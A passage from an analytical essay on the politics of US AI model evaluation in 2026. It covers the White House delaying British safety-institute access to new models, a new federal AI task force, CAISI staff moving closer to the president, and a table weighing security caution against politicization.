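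The senior official gave Politico a second reason, that the developers are "American companies", and claimed that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. If that policy was already well established, it's odd that the White House needed to ask. Britain is also one of America's closest intelligence partners.

Politics may have played a part. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for international standards at the United Nations on September 22, two days before Politico's story. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) connects the request with President Trump's view that "globalist" organizations should not interfere in the development of American models. But the timing is weak evidence, because officials may have made the request before the speech.

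The best explanation seems to be that the White House came to treat the first look at a new model as a national asset. It delayed British tests but did not dismiss any British findings. Because developers may replace a model within months, even a short delay makes a test less valuable.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force and, according to the *Washington Examiner*, chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Clayton also became the president's "AI czar", to coordinate federal efforts to keep the American lead. Five days later, the task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. This went beyond September's voluntary accord, in which Trump had asked companies for "tremendous self-policing".

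Reports then emerged that CAISI's leaders would move closer to the president. According to Reuters, which cited The Information, the White House attributed the move of three senior officials to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The same report said that about six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to manage CAISI jointly. The White House's influence over the center therefore began at the Commerce Department's request, before the halt to the center's reports.

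In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The officials and The Information's sources were all anonymous, but they seem to be different people, which makes the main claim more credible. The White House did not answer specific questions but said that Trump had formally established the Super Intelligence Force and had commissioned a report from his science advisers on risks.

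Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that a center close to the president could gain prominence and money, both of which it needs. The center's annual budget is about an eighth of UK AISI's. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and Chris Fall then held the post for three months.

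Both arguments are predictions, and no one has yet shown that the White House changed a finding. The creation of the task force fits a change of priorities, and Clayton's appointment suggests that security is one of them. The effect of moving the officials is less clear. It gives them better access to decisions, which is how experts gain influence in Haas's theory, but it also removes some of the distance from the White House that let NIST's measurements seem neutral. NIST scientists have long helped companies compare products without telling anyone which to buy. Officials who answer to the president's advisers will find it harder to claim that neutrality, particularly abroad.

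### How the three readings compare

The table shows which reading fits each event best, along with the quality of the evidence.

| Event | Evidence | Best reading | Main difficulty for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of Chinese models, 2025–26 | Published evaluations and White House instructions | Changed priorities | Officials chose a political question and used the results to promote American products |
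| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | The signed order | Security caution | One official helps set the standard and applies it |
| Halt to CAISI's reports, June 2026 | Unnamed sources, then a second news organization five months later | Changed priorities | It also stopped reports that carried little risk |
| Unpublished framework, August 2026 | Several news reports and a refusal to release documents | Security caution | Basic rules are secret as well as test questions |
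| Request about British access, September 2026 | Officials of both countries, Anthropic's announcement and UK AISI's director | Changed priorities | The president's hostility to "globalist" bodies |
| Return of British access, October 2026 | One newspaper, then a test of an unreleased model | Changed priorities | No public explanation |
| Super Intelligence Force and CAISI's move, October 2026 | A White House statement and unnamed officials | Changed priorities | CAISI loses distance from politicians |

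Taken together, these events give some support to the view that evaluation is being politicized, though politicization is not the best explanation for any one of them. Security and changed priorities can each explain why officials kept one thing secret. They explain less well why the same administration publicized CAISI's results about Chinese models, then stopped CAISI's reports, withheld the framework and put CAISI's leaders under the president's advisers. All of these steps gave political officials more control over what the public learns. If CAISI resumes publishing and its first reports again concern only foreign models, politicization will become the most likely explanation. Reports that criticized an American model would be strong evidence against it.

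### What has survived

The evaluators' cooperation has held up better than their independence. A month after the reported halt, CAISI was still a member of the Network when it issued its guide to automated evaluations, and CAISI tested Kimi K3 with UK AISI that month. Scale AI later published the chemistry benchmark it had developed with CAISI, so outside partners can still release some of their joint work.

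The center has also kept supporters who have little else in common. OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI in the week before the halt, and a Republican senator defended its publications soon after. OpenAI may prefer a federal tester it knows to stricter rules written by someone else, but its support makes it harder for officials to claim that nobody needs the center's reports. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, evaluators in the United States also use UK AISI's Inspect. Copies they have already installed will keep working during disputes between governments.

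There is no sign so far that evaluators have split into national camps, as seismologists did in 1959. UK AISI and CAISI have not publicly contradicted each other about what any model can do. But this is weaker evidence of agreement than it would have been a year earlier, because CAISI no longer publishes the reports in which a disagreement would appear.
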